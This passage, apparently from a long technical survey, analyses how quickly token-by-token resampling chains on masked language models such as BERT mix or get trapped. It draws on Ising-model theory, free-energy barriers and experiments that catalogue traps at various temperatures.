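In the French example, *maison* (house) can change to *château* (castle) without an agreement error only while all four words that agree with the noun have forms that fit both genders. Suppose each of the four has such a form half the time, independently of the others, and all grammatical sentences are equally probable. Then there is no energy barrier, but all four words fit both genders only 1/16 of the time, and the uniform chain has to propose *château* in the right position during one of these periods. With a six-word sentence and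 a vocabulary of 50,000, a chain in its long-run distribution makes this change about once in 4.8 million steps. If *maison* and *château* are the only nouns, the conductance bound gives a mixing time of at least 1.2 million steps. Resampling could find *château* sooner, but the factor of 16 would remain, and it would double with each additional word that has to agree.

A large number of texts can also speed up escape if they lie at the top of the barrier. Suppose 1,000 texts lie between two basins, each 10 nats up, and the chain is as likely to propose each of them as it was to propose V. It then crosses 1,000 times as often as it did through V alone, as if there were a single text about 3 nats up. The escape time at τ = 1 therefore depends on more than the energy barrier, and a calculation for text has to count the texts at the top of the barrier as well as those in the basin. The mean-field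 model in the next section makes this count possible.

### What the low-temperature theorems assume

The conductance bound holds at any temperature, but the exponential law and the Eyring-Kramers law describe the limit in which τ goes to zero while the number of states stays fixed. Only the exponent matters for the exponential law. A factor of a million in front of e^(Γ/τ) is compatible with the theorem of Cirillo and colleagues, because it becomes negligible next to the exponential as τ goes to zero.

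For text, the search factor may not be negligible at any temperature that people use. With a barrier of 10 nats and a search factor of a million, the logarithm of the escape time is 10/τ + 13.8, where 13.8 is the logarithm of the search factor. That term is less than a tenth of the barrier term, 10/τ, only when τ is below about 0.07, and at τ = 1 it is the larger of the two.

The theorems also describe a chain that almost always leaves by the lowest pass, which is often untrue at τ = 1. The passes "San Angeles" and "Los Francisco" differ by 1.6 nats, so if they are the only two, about one crossing in six goes through the higher one at τ = 1, compared with one in 600 at τ = 0.25.

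The target also differs. As the magnet's temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability collects on the q uniform arrangements, and a "basin" is little more than one of them. A language model at τ = 1 spreads its probability over an enormous number of texts, and the most probable one may be unlike a typical sample. If so, the time to reach it is a poor guide to how long the chain needs to produce representative text.

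The general theorems cover any finite chain with the right low-temperature behaviour, including chains over text. But getting a number from them requires knowing the barrier, which researchers have mostly worked out for spin models. For the three-dimensional magnet with opposite faces joined and sides K ≤ L ≤ M, the barrier is exactly 2KL + 2K + 2, in units where each pair of neighbours with different spins adds 1 to the energy. The proof relies on the regular grid and on only neighbours interacting, and it requires K to be at least 2,829. Bet and colleagues apply their results to similar magnets and to probabilistic cellular automata, which are grids that update all their cells at once. The margin theorem for masked models, covered in a later section, is a rare result about text.

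Masked models raise another difficulty because there is no formula for their energy. Cirillo and colleagues define a substitute, the virtual energy, from how the stationary probabilities shrink as the temperature falls. It exists for every chain in their class, even one whose moves don't balance in pairs. However, its general formula requires minimizing over a large family of graphs on the state space, and they call it intractable for all practical purposes.

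## Does the barrier grow with the length of the text?

In the translation example, the six-word sentence had a barrier of 9 nats, of which 6 came from the switch between languages and 3 from the words in the minority language. In a sixty-word text under the same rule, the best route would still need only one switch, but thirty words would be in the minority at the halfway point, so the barrier would be 36 nats. The barrier therefore grows with length if each word has to fit the whole text, but not if it has to fit only its neighbours.

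Two toy models show how these cases differ. In both, a text has n tokens, each in language A or language B, and the chain resamples one token at a time at τ = 1.

### When only neighbours have to agree

The first model is the one-dimensional Ising model, in which each pair of adjacent tokens in different languages adds J nats of energy. Starting from a text entirely in A, the chain can change the first or last token to the other language, which raises the energy by J. The text then has one switch point, and moving it along by one token doesn't change the energy. The barrier is therefore J, whether the text has 20 tokens or 20,000.

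Longer texts still take longer to convert, because the switch point drifts at random and usually returns to the end where it started. Only about one attempt in 2n reaches the other end. If texts with several switch points are rare, the mean time from all A to all B is roughly n²eᴶ + n³ updates. For J = 4 and n = 20, that is about 30,000 updates.

In longer texts, several switch points appear at once. At J = 4, the average text of 100 tokens has 1.8 of them, and the stretches between them average about 56 tokens in very long texts. Such texts are patchworks, so the chain no longer has two basins to be trapped in. A theorem by Sana and colleagues, which the next section covers, guarantees mixing in order n log n updates at any length n if the influences of the other tokens on the redraw of a given token always sum to less than 1. Here the sum is tanh J, which is below 1 for every J.

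### When every pair has to agree

In the second model, every pair of tokens in different languages adds J/n nats, however far apart the two tokens are. Dividing by n keeps the total pull on each token about the same in short and long texts. If k tokens are in B, the energy is

(J/n) × k(n − k)

The chain changes k by at most one per update, so it must pass through k = n/2, where the energy is Jn/4. At J = 4, this energy barrier is 20 nats for 20 tokens and 100 nats for 100 tokens.

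These figures greatly overstate the delay, because they ignore how many mixed texts there are. With 20 tokens, 184,756 different texts have ten tokens in each language, and the chain can cross through any of them. To account for this, physicists subtract the entropy from the energy. The result is the free energy. For a long text with a share x = k/n of its tokens in B, the free energy per token is approximately

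f(x) = J x(1 − x) + x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)

At J = 4, the peak at x = 1/2 has a free energy of 1 − 0.693 = 0.307 nats per token. The minimum is at about 2% B rather than at pure A, because a few stray tokens can go in many places. The free energy there is −0.020, so the barrier is about 0.33 nats per token, or 6.5 nats in total at n = 20 and 33 nats at n = 100. These totals correspond to escape factors of about 700 and 10¹⁴.

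The actual waits are longer by a prefactor that grows with n. Since k moves along a line, the previous section's formula for passage times gives the mean time from all A to all B. The table compares this time with the theorem's bound for the first model, both at J = 4.

| Tokens | Neighbours only: upper bound on mixing time | All pairs: mean time from A to B | All pairs, at 1,000 updates per second |
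|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 131,000 | 102,000 | 100 seconds |
| 50 | 395,000 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 50 days |
| 100 | 893,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 3 million years |

The crossing times of the two models differ by a factor of only three or four at 20 tokens, but by a far larger factor at 100 tokens. An experiment on short sentences may therefore not show which of the two a language model resembles.

### The threshold at J = 2

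The free-energy barrier disappears if the coupling J is weak enough:

| J | Energy barrier per token | Free-energy barrier per token | Free-energy barrier, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.115 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.327 | 33 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.809 | 81 |

When J is 2 or below, mixed texts are numerous enough to outweigh the penalty. The free energy then has a single basin, with its minimum at half A and half B. The energy barrier is still Jn/4, but it no longer determines how long the chain takes to mix. Raising the target to a power α multiplies J by α, so sharpening the target (α > 1) can raise J above 2.

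Physicists know the all-pairs model as the Curie-Weiss or mean-field Ising model. Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, prove how its mixing time depends on a parameter β, which equals J/2 here:

- Below J = 2, the distance from the target stays near its maximum and then drops abruptly at about n ln n/(2 − J) updates. For J = 1 and 100 tokens, this happens after about 460 updates.
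- At J = 2, the mixing time is of order n^(3/2).
- Above J = 2, it is at least exponential in n.

They also study a chain with J above 2 that is restricted to texts with at least half their tokens in A. This restricted chain mixes in order n log n updates. The unrestricted chain is therefore metastable, with one basin for each language.

### Grids and trees

Many networks of dependencies fall between a line and a network that links every pair. *Approximation Method to Metastability* (Kim and Seo, 2022) gives the barrier on a square grid with opposite edges joined as 2K + 2 broken links, where K is the length of the shorter side. A grid of 100 by 100 sites has a barrier of 202 J, and the barrier for grids of this shape grows as the square root of the number of sites, n. In three dimensions it grows as n^(2/3). *Energy Landscape and Metastability of Stochastic Ising and Potts Models* conjectures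 a formula for higher dimensions under which the growth would approach linear as the dimension increases. These energy barriers determine the escape time only at low temperature.

Trees are a more natural comparison for text because grammars describe sentences as trees. Suppose each word has to agree only with the words directly above and below it in a binary tree. The chain can then convert one branch at a time, with about one broken link per level. The number of levels grows as the logarithm of n, so the barrier does too, and the escape time grows only as a power of n. Jacquier and Ruszel (2025), in *Emergence of metastability on the hyperbolic lattice*, cite earlier proofs that Ising models on trees relax in at most polynomial time when the boundary spins are free.

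### Which model does real text resemble?

Most documents are in one language, which is consistent with the neighbours-only model. With J = 12, about 94% of that model's 10,000-token texts would be in one language, and the barrier would still be only 12 nats.

Long-range statistics are more informative. In the neighbours-only model, once a reader knows the previous token, earlier ones don't help predict the next. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many English sources the next token keeps getting easier to predict as the context grows to about 10,000 characters. It concludes that text has direct dependencies or interactions over such distances.

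Correlations in the neighbours-only model also decay exponentially with distance. At J = 4, two tokens 100 positions apart are in the same language only 51% of the time. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) measured the mutual information between parts of speech, which is how much knowing one helps predict the other, and found that it decays with distance more like a power law than an exponential. This also holds for distance measured through the syntax tree, which is evidence against a model with links only between grammatical neighbours. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) doubted that a similar measurement on characters had properly shown a power law in standard texts, but agreed that long-range correlations exist.

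These statistics don't prove that distant words constrain each other directly. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow improvement to uncertainty about the text's effective grammar, which a reader resolves gradually. On this view, distant words are related because they share a hidden cause.

A hidden cause can obstruct an edit chain just as much. Suppose a writer first chooses one of two languages, then puts each token in that language with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Texts with half their tokens in each language are improbable under either choice, and the log of their total probability falls by about 0.51 nats per token. The barrier therefore grows in proportion to length, although no token affects another once the language is fixed. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) analyses almost the same distribution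 and derives this rate.

Cai and Shi also measured how quickly one can tell which of two sources real text comes from. This matters because a chain can change language by redrawing one token only if the other tokens leave some doubt about the language. In the hidden-language example, that doubt shrinks exponentially with the number of visible tokens. For German and English text, their estimate of the remaining uncertainty fell 91-fold between 1 and 256 tokens, and for code and prose it fell 183-fold between 1 and 1,024. From 12 to 256 tokens, a power function fitted both declines better than an exponential, with exponents between −0.94 and −1.15.

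Taken at face value, this would make crossings far more common in long texts than the all-pairs model predicts. But the classifiers in that range used only counts of tokens and adjacent pairs, so they may have remained uncertain where a better classifier would not. Cai and Shi say that the result neither confirms nor excludes exponential decay.

Neither toy model reproduces how much information neighbouring passages share in real text. *L²M* (2025) and *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) both used language models to estimate this amount and found that it grows as a power of the passages' length. The second paper found exponents between 0.56 and 0.66 over three orders of magnitude, with no sign of levelling off. In the neighbours-only model, two adjacent passages share at most one bit. In the all-pairs model at J = 4, they share about one bit, which identifies the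 dominant language. Real passages also share names, subjects and style, each of which may create its own barriers.

If the penalty for joining two unrelated halves grew at the same rate as this shared information, barriers would grow roughly as n^0.6, much as they do on a grid. This is only a guess, because the shared information measures how much the right first half helps predict the second, and the penalty for a wrong first half could be much larger.

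The architecture of language models also leaves open whether the barrier grows with length. Attention lets a token draw on every other token in its context, with weights that sum to one, similar to the factor 1/n in the all-pairs model. But a trained model can put most of the weight on nearby tokens. When Nie and colleagues replaced a single wrong-language token, many answers stayed in the right language, which suggests that recent tokens have a strong influence. On RoBERTa, another masked model, Sana and colleagues found that longer texts needed a higher temperature for fast mixing, although the change from slow to fast was smoother than in the Ising model.

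The barrier probably grows with length for some properties of a text but not for others. If a novel mentions a city once, the words around it constrain which city it can be, so the barrier to changing it should be about the same as in a single sentence. If the novel mentions the city fifty times, each mention makes the others harder to change. Language, subject and the names of main characters are more like the city mentioned fifty times, so their barriers probably grow with length. None of these studies measured how fast they grow.

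### What the toy models leave out

Both models treat the two languages as equally probable. If each token in B instead has more than about 1.07 nats of extra energy in the all-pairs model at J = 4, the B basin disappears, and a chain started there moves to A without crossing a barrier. With less extra energy, the basin survives, but its share of the target's probability shrinks exponentially with length. A chain started in B can then be trapped in text that would rarely appear in samples from the target.

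The models also let every token change, whereas a real chain often has to keep a prompt fixed. Jacquier and Ruszel study the Ising model on hyperbolic lattices, which branch outwards like trees, with a weak field that favours one spin and a boundary fixed to the other. They show that for a certain range of field strengths, the state that matches the boundary becomes metastable, although earlier work had found only fast relaxation on such graphs with free or favourable boundaries. Similarly, an English prompt could help to keep the rest of the text in English when the target rewards French. However, their proof applies to a regular lattice at very low temperature.

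Finally, each token in the toy models has only one alternative, its counterpart in the other language. Real text also has the search factors and grammatical barriers of the earlier examples, which can make it slow to change even when each token interacts only with its neighbours.

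## What has been proved about resampling one token at a time?

Sana and colleagues proved two theorems about single-token resampling on masked models. The first guarantees fast mixing if the tokens influence each other weakly, and the second guarantees slow escape from a basin if every token that leads out of it has a low enough score. Both theorems hold, but neither gives a useful number for BERT at the temperatures where it writes coherent text. Their evidence also doesn't prove slow mixing for a basin of exclamation marks, which they present as a certified example.

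### The rectangle test

In *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, Young, Chen and You (2023) use a sentence that begins "Brown cats". A chain can change this to "White dogs" through either "White cats" or "Brown dogs". For each edit, a masked model gives the log-ratio of the new token's probability to the old one's. If the model's predictions all came from one distribution π over whole texts, the log-ratios along either route would have the same sum, ln π(White dogs) − ln π(Brown cats). The rectangle test computes the difference δ between the two sums. If δ is nonzero for even one rectangle of four such texts, no single distribution fits the model's predictions.

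Sana and colleagues tested 300 random rectangles per model, using web passages and replacement tokens from each model's own top 50 predictions.

| Model | Mean size of δ (nats) |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.644 |
| BERT-large | 0.798 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.735 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 | 0.000 |

GPT-2's result of zero follows from how the model defines probabilities, so this result is only a check that the test works. The discrepancies were larger for pairs of tokens that influenced each other more. In an earlier, equivalent comparison on 7,431 sets of four two-token phrases, Young and colleagues found mean gaps of 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large.

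A distribution over texts of L tokens has |V|ᴸ − 1 free numbers, and a left-to-right model specifies exactly that many. A masked model that predicts each token from all the others specifies nearly L times as many, and its architecture doesn't force the resulting conditional probabilities to be consistent with a single joint distribution.

A δ of 0.7 means that the two routes give probability ratios between the final and starting texts that differ by a factor of about two. That is small compared with a barrier of 11 nats, but the differences can add up. Changing ten tokens from first to last differs by 45 rectangles from changing them from last to first. If each rectangle contributed 0.7 nats with a random sign, the log ratios from these two routes would typically differ by about 5 nats.

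*Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors* (2022) describes the long-run distribution of such a chain as a compromise between the incompatible predictions. The compromise also depends on which tokens the user holds fixed. *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective* (2026) points out that each choice of fixed values produces its own stationary distribution, and that no joint distribution is common to them all. A chain with a fixed prompt may therefore favour different continuations than a chain that can change every token favours when it happens to contain the same prompt.

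When δ is nonzero, traffic between some pairs of texts is also unequal in the two directions, so the earlier argument that limits the speed of escape no longer applies. At low temperature, the exponential law still holds with the virtual energy of Cirillo and colleagues in place of the missing energy. For resampling, the height of a step is then the virtual energy of the starting text plus the score gap between the best token at that position and the token drawn. Sana and colleagues work directly with the model's predictions instead of using virtual energy.

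### Fast mixing when influences are weak

The influence of position j on position i is the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions at i for two texts that differ only at j. Let α be the largest sum of the influences on any one position. If α is less than 1, the number of updates needed to come within a distance ε of the long-run distribution is at most

n/(1 − α) × (ln n + ln(1/ε))

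For 20 tokens and α = 0.5, the chain mixes within about 175 updates.

The proof compares two copies of the chain that start from different texts. At each step, both copies redraw the same position, with the draws coordinated to agree as often as possible. Let p be the highest probability, over all positions, that the copies differ at that position. When the copies redraw position i, the chance that they differ there afterwards is at most the sum of the influences on i, each multiplied by the chance that the copies differ at the influencing position. This sum is at most αp. Each position is chosen with probability 1/n, so each step multiplies the bound on p by 1 − (1 − α)/n. The chance that the copies differ anywhere is at most np, which gives the result. The proof does not require the predictions to fit a joint distribution.

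Sana and colleagues define α by the influences that a position receives, but their proof adds up the influences that a position exerts. The slip is harmless, because Dyer, Goldberg and Jerrum (2009) showed in *Matrix norms and rapid mixing for spin systems* that it is enough for either sum to be below 1. The condition on received influences is called Dobrushin's condition. According to *Trickle-down Theorems via C-Lorentzian Polynomials II* (2025), Dobrushin originally used it to show that certain infinite systems have only one equilibrium distribution, and researchers later noticed that it also implies rapid mixing.

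How close the condition comes to the true threshold depends on the model. In the all-pairs model of two languages, α is about J/2, so the condition holds up to the true threshold at J = 2. It is less accurate on a square grid, where *Perfect sampling of Ising spin glasses with bounding chains* (2026) gives a bound on the influences that guarantees fast mixing only for J below about 0.51, while the true threshold is about 0.88.

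Raising the temperature weakens every influence. Sana and colleagues prove that the influence of j on i is at most Δᵢⱼ/(4τ), where Δᵢⱼ is the most a change at j can shift the difference between two tokens' scores at i. For texts of any given length, a high enough temperature therefore guarantees fast mixing.

To find out how high, they estimated α for BERT on a 14-token sentence and got 1.04 at τ = 10 and 0.94 at τ = 11. Both figures are lower bounds because the estimate covers only some of the possible contexts, so the condition fails at τ = 10 and may also fail at τ = 11. In their experiments, chains began to mix quickly at a much lower temperature, about 1.5 to 2. The comparison is rough because part of that evidence comes from RoBERTa, but the gap is far too large for the difference in models to explain.

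Their explanation is that α measures the worst case, so a few coherent contexts in which BERT's predictions are sharply peaked can make it large. They conjecture that at these temperatures the chain soon leaves coherent text and spends most of its time in gibberish, where tokens influence each other much less. In *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, Sheriff (2026) similarly found that in a trained model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, a token's influence decayed exponentially with distance on average, but not in the worst case. A theorem based on average influences might come closer to the observed temperature, but Sana and colleagues leave this to future work.

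### Slow escape when every exit scores badly

The second theorem concerns a set B of texts. Suppose that whenever replacing a token would take the chain out of B, the current token scores at least Δ higher than the replacement. Then the chain leaves B with probability at most

|V| e^(−Δ/τ)

per step.

The proof uses the fact that the model draws each token with probability proportional to e^(score/τ). The sum of these terms over the vocabulary includes the current token's term, so any particular exit token has probability at most e^(−Δ/τ). Each position has fewer than |V| exit tokens, so their total probability is at most |V| e^(−Δ/τ). This bound holds at every position, so it also holds when the chain picks the position at random.

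Sana and colleagues also require the current token to be the highest-scoring one at any position with an exit, but the proof doesn't use this. Since the bound applies to every text in B, it also limits the conductance of B. If B holds at most half of the long-run probability, then

t_mix(1/4) ≥ e^(Δ/τ)/(4|V|)

The strongest trap they found on BERT was a string of fifteen full stops, where the smallest margin was 7.46. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 tokens, so at τ = 1 the theorem gives a mixing time of at least 0.014 steps. The chain actually stayed in this trap for 4,950 of its 10,000 steps. The bound is correct, but it only exceeds one step when Δ/τ is above 11.7. For the same margin, it improves quickly as the temperature falls:

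| Temperature | Lower bound on mixing time (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 75 million |

These figures assume that the string holds at most half of the long-run probability, which becomes less certain at low temperatures.

Most of the loss at τ = 1 comes from the factor |V|, which covers the case where every token in the vocabulary is as likely as the best exit. But BERT gave the full stop a probability of at least 0.997 at each position, so the chance of any change is at most 0.3% per step, and the average wait for one is at least 333 steps. The rest of the difference may come from changes that the chain soon reversed. Sana and colleagues detected traps by checking whether the text's meaning, as measured by an embedding model, had stopped drifting, so replacing one full stop and then restoring it would not necessarily have ended the trap.

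The theorem also can't account for barriers that take many steps to climb. In the all-pairs model with J = 4 and 100 tokens, the margin of a single redraw is always below 4 nats, so the theorem can't give a mixing time above about 7 updates. The actual mean time from one language to the other is about 10¹⁷ updates, because the chain has to take many unfavourable steps in a row. Sana and colleagues note that the mixing time would be exponential in the length of the text if Δ grew in proportion to that length, but in the all-pairs model the time is exponential even though Δ doesn't grow.

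Something similar may explain why 13 of the 17 traps they detected failed the margin condition. They compared each token with every possible replacement, which treats a single text as the whole basin. If a better-scoring replacement only leads to another wording in the same basin, it isn't an exit, so a larger set B might still satisfy the condition.

### A basin of exclamation marks

Sana and colleagues tried another approach for texts of 100 tokens in which at least 90 are exclamation marks. They sampled 200 texts with exactly 90 marks in random positions and used BERT's predictions to calculate the expected change in the number of marks after one step. This drift was positive for all 200 texts:

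| Temperature | Smallest drift | Median drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.066 |

The drift can't exceed 0.1, because only ten of the 100 positions can gain a mark. The paper concludes from these results, by "a standard drift argument", that the escape time grows exponentially with the length of the text.

The standard argument has two conditions, which Oliveto and Witt (2012) state in *Erratum*, a correction to their earlier theorem. The average drift away from the exit must be at least some fixed amount throughout an interval, and large jumps must be exponentially rare. The escape time is then exponential in the width of the interval. The jump condition holds here because each step changes the number of marks by at most one. But Sana and colleagues measured the drift only at 90 marks, one edge of the basin, which is not enough to establish the drift condition.

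A simple chain shows why the rest of the interval matters. Suppose that at 90 marks the count rises with probability 0.05 and falls with probability 0.01, so the drift is 0.04, and that above 90 it falls with probability 0.05 and never rises. From 91, the count returns to 90 after 20 steps on average, and then has another chance to leave. The mean escape time from 90 is 200 steps, however long the text is. If the count instead had no drift above 90, the escape time would grow roughly as the square of the interval's width, as results in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) show for unbiased random walks.

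The sample is also small compared with the about 10⁵⁸ texts that have exactly 90 marks, and the chain might leave through kinds of text that random sampling rarely produces. All the sampled texts had the same length, so the measurements don't show how the drift changes as texts get longer.

BERT probably favours exclamation marks over a wide range of counts, so the escape time may well be exponential. A proof would need a lower bound on the drift for every text with, say, 90 to 95 marks, and for the corresponding range at other lengths.

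Even a proof of slow escape would not establish slow mixing. For example, a model could ignore the context and give the exclamation mark a probability of 0.96 at every position. With 90 marks among 100 tokens, its drift is 0.06, close to the median for BERT at τ = 1, and the escape time is exponential in the length. But α is zero, and the 100-token chain mixes within 600 updates. Slow escape doesn't delay mixing here because the basin holds more than 99% of the long-run probability.

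The condition that B holds at most half of the long-run probability excludes such cases. Sana and colleagues don't report checking it for the exclamation marks or for any of the traps. Estimating this probability directly would be difficult if the chain mixes slowly, but may be unnecessary. If chains started from ordinary 100-token passages also took exponentially long to reach the exclamation marks, mixing would be slow whichever side held more of the probability.

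## What do these chains do when run on real models?

On BERT and similar masked models, a chain's behaviour depends heavily on the temperature τ. Near zero, the text stops changing. At τ = 1, the chain keeps moving between texts but sometimes gets stuck, usually for a few dozen rounds of edits and occasionally for thousands. Far above τ = 2, it moves freely, but the text is gibberish.

The standard experiment of Sana and colleagues runs a chain on BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model, for 10,000 updates, starting from a 20-token web passage. Each update redraws only one token, so the number of updates can make a run look longer than it is. A sweep is as many updates as the text has tokens, so it redraws each token once on average. The standard run therefore lasts 500 sweeps.

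### From frozen text to gibberish

Sana and colleagues tracked changes in meaning with an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. The cosine distance between two texts is 0 if their vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In one experiment, chains started from a passage about rabies and ran at several temperatures. At τ = 0.1, the text stayed within a distance of about 0.05 of the original for thousands of steps. From about step 3,000 to step 8,000, it included the claim that population control and vaccination had "prevented the spread of rabies from spreading to a number of countries". At τ = 0.01, the distance stayed below 0.01 and the text barely changed in 10,000 steps, although the chain redrew each token more than 400 times.

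The chain freezes because a low temperature turns small score gaps into large differences in probability. At τ = 0.1, a token that scores 1 nat below the best one is e^10, or about 22,000, times less likely to be drawn. At τ = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 nats has the same effect. The chain soon reaches a text in which nearly every token is BERT's first choice given the others, and after that the text rarely changes. It may still be bad writing, as the repeated "spread" shows.

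Above τ = 2 the text loses its meaning, and by τ = 10 it contains strings like "guarantees easiest reeling coin". These are single examples, so they show the range of behaviour but not the temperature at which a typical passage starts to change.

### Seventeen traps at τ = 1

To search more systematically, Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains at τ = 1 for 10,000 steps each. They flagged a trap wherever the average cosine drift over 300 steps fell below 0.12. They found 17 traps, which lasted between 150 and 4,950 steps, with a mean of 671.

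For each trap, they measured how far the current token at each position outscored its best alternative. The table gives the smallest of these margins for eight of the traps. A negative margin means BERT scored another token higher somewhere in the text.

| Text (shortened) | Steps held | Smallest margin (nats) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen full stops | 4,950 | 7.46 | Perfect |
| theme song for jesus christ superstar | 650 | 0.56 | Perfect |
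| winners are awarded 2 points | 350 | 0.06 | Perfect |
| it took me a moment to figure out | 350 | 0.01 | Perfect |
| winners were awarded 2 points, while | 1,200 | −1.06 | Approximate |
| 'six months ago, you mean.' 'six' | 1,050 | −1.09 | Approximate |
| 9. honest response to you. 10. fan | 650 | −9.56 | Approximate |
| population density was (approx.) 7.5 | 300 | −0.22 | Approximate |

In a perfect trap, every token is the one BERT rates most probable for its position, which is the condition in the slow-escape theorem. Four of the 17 traps met this condition. The other 13 were approximate, meaning BERT rated a different token as more probable in at least one position.

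Whether a trap is perfect or approximate is a weak predictor of how long it lasts. Perfect traps last 1,575 steps on average, but only 450 if the full stops are excluded, compared with 393 for approximate traps. Sana and colleagues found that the average margin over all positions tracks duration better than the smallest margin does. Even so, the full stops lasted more than sixteen times as long as the population-density sentence, though their average margins were nearly the same, at 9.14 and 9.23 nats.

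Most of these traps must have been groups of similar texts rather than single, unchanging ones, and each recorded sentence is one member of its group. In the sentence about winners and losers, "while" scores 1.06 nats below the token BERT scores highest, so a redraw picks it at most 26% of the time. If the text had 20 tokens, the chain redrew that position about 60 times in 1,200 steps and must have replaced and restored "while" many times. One token in the "honest response" text scores 9.56 nats below the best alternative, which makes it about 14,000 times less likely, so the chain would almost certainly have replaced it at the first redraw.

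Sana and colleagues call the mechanism collective stability. Most words in the sentence are firmly fixed, and they keep restricting the others to a few options. They also found families of related traps. Four traps in one chain followed the same Wikipedia template, "the population density was … per square mile", and the chain cycled within this family for over 3,000 steps. Given the durations in the table and the overall mean, the chain spent at most about 1,300 of those steps in the four traps. It presumably spent the rest between them, with the wording changing too fast for the detector. If so, the basin was larger than the catalogue suggests, and the chain stayed in it longer.

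### Why a trap can be nonsense

The sentence about *Jesus Christ Superstar* fits Sana and colleagues' explanation of coherent traps. When a text states something specific, the training data leave little doubt about any one word given the rest.

The same mutual support can keep a chain at a nonsensical sentence. One chain settled on a sentence that defines spin "by decreasing the periodic table so that no sufficiently large spike exists", then gives the opposite method as an alternative and mentions the periodic table again. If the chain deletes "table" in either place, the words "the periodic" and the other mention make "table" much more likely than any other word to fill the gap.

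These nonsense examples and the guacamole sentence, which lasted 8,000 steps, all come from separate runs. The paper describes such traps as typical of "moderate-to-low temperatures" but doesn't give the temperature of each run, so the 8,000 steps aren't directly comparable with the catalogue's durations.

In the catalogue, traps are long but usually temporary. Their mean duration is 671 steps, or about 34 sweeps of a 20-token text. The full stops lasted 330 sweeps of only 15 steps each, since that text had 15 tokens. The 17 traps took up about 11,400 of the 300,000 steps, or less than 4%. A trap still in progress when its run ended would have lasted longer than recorded, but this can't have affected most of the short ones unless many of them began near the end of a run.

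### When do two chains meet?

A chain that rarely sits in a detected trap may still mix slowly, because it can wander within a large basin. To test for this, Sana and colleagues started two chains on RoBERTa-base from unrelated passages of the same length. They coordinated the redraws to agree as often as possible, as in the proof of the fast-mixing theorem, so texts that become identical stay identical. They recorded the first step at which the two texts matched.

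Pairs met quickly at high temperatures, but at low temperatures the typical pair did not meet within 10,000 steps. The boundary was at about τ = 1.5 to 2 and rose as the texts got longer.

Fast meetings are strong evidence that the starting text no longer matters. If 90% of pairs started from two given texts have met by some step, the distributions of the two chains at that step are at most 0.1 apart in total variation distance. But two chains can take a long time to meet even if each mixes quickly by itself. For example, if two chains over 20-token texts draw the same token only half the time whenever their texts differ anywhere, they would become identical only about once in a million steps. The failures to meet at low temperature are therefore consistent with trapping but don't prove it. The low-temperature runs on rabies make trapping the likelier explanation.

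A second experiment seems to put the boundary lower. On BERT, Sana and colleagues counted the steps until a text's cosine distance from its starting point reached 1. At τ = 1.4, the median count grew in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of tokens. This growth matches their theorem for weak influences. At τ = 1, the distance after 10,000 steps levelled off, which they considered consistent with fast mixing.

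However, a chain needs about n ln n steps just to redraw every position at least once, or 72 on average for 20 tokens. The same pattern could appear if a chain replaced its original words, moved into a neighbouring basin and stayed there. Distance from the start measures how quickly a chain moves away from its first text, but mixing also requires it to visit all other texts in the right proportions. The RoBERTa experiment tests mixing better, though the two models' scores may differ in scale, so τ = 1.5 may not have the same effect on both.

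The RoBERTa boundary is also close to the temperature at which BERT's text loses its meaning. If RoBERTa's text loses its meaning at a similar temperature, a chain has at best a narrow range of temperatures in which it mixes within a few hundred sweeps and still produces meaningful sentences.

### The first samplers on BERT

Researchers noticed the trapping problem as soon as they ran such chains. In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, Wang and Cho started from 40 mask tokens and redrew one position at a time from BERT's 100 most probable tokens. They warned that samplers with local moves tend to get stuck in one mode of the distribution, and advised running several chains or starting from different sentences. Human raters gave BERT-base's sentences an average fluency of 2.65 out of 4, compared with 2.80 for the first GPT model's, but BERT's were more varied.

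These redraws don't sample from the joint distribution that the paper defined. After colleagues at New York University pointed out the error, Cho explained in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak* that he had overlooked how changing one token also changes BERT's scores at all the other positions.

In *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) started from an explicit energy instead. They based it on BERT's scores for the tokens actually present, masking each token in turn and summing either the raw scores or the log-probabilities. BERT's predictions served only as proposals, which the Metropolis-Hastings rule accepted or rejected. This gives the chain a known target distribution, but each decision requires a separate pass through the model for every token in the text.

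In one study, chains on BERT moved to a new text in only 8 to 10% of steps, which the researchers interpreted as slow mixing. Replacing several tokens at once raised the share to about 20%, and in a translation task it raised the share from about 12% to 41%. These rates are weak evidence about barriers. A chain that rejects nine proposals out of ten needs about ten times as many steps to make the same moves, whereas a barrier can multiply the number of steps by millions.

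Goyal and colleagues noticed that strings of full stops have very low energy under both of their definitions and are also highly predictable under GPT-2. The longest trap in the later catalogue was a string of this kind. The GPT-2 result suggests that BERT's inconsistent predictions aren't the only cause of this basin, so a chain that targets GPT-2's distribution might get caught in it too.

### A chain that sometimes starts again

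*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* reports much longer runs. In serial reproduction experiments in psychology, people retell a message one after another, as in the game of Telephone, and the changes gradually reveal what people expect to hear. Here, BERT-base takes the place of the people and redraws one random token at a time.

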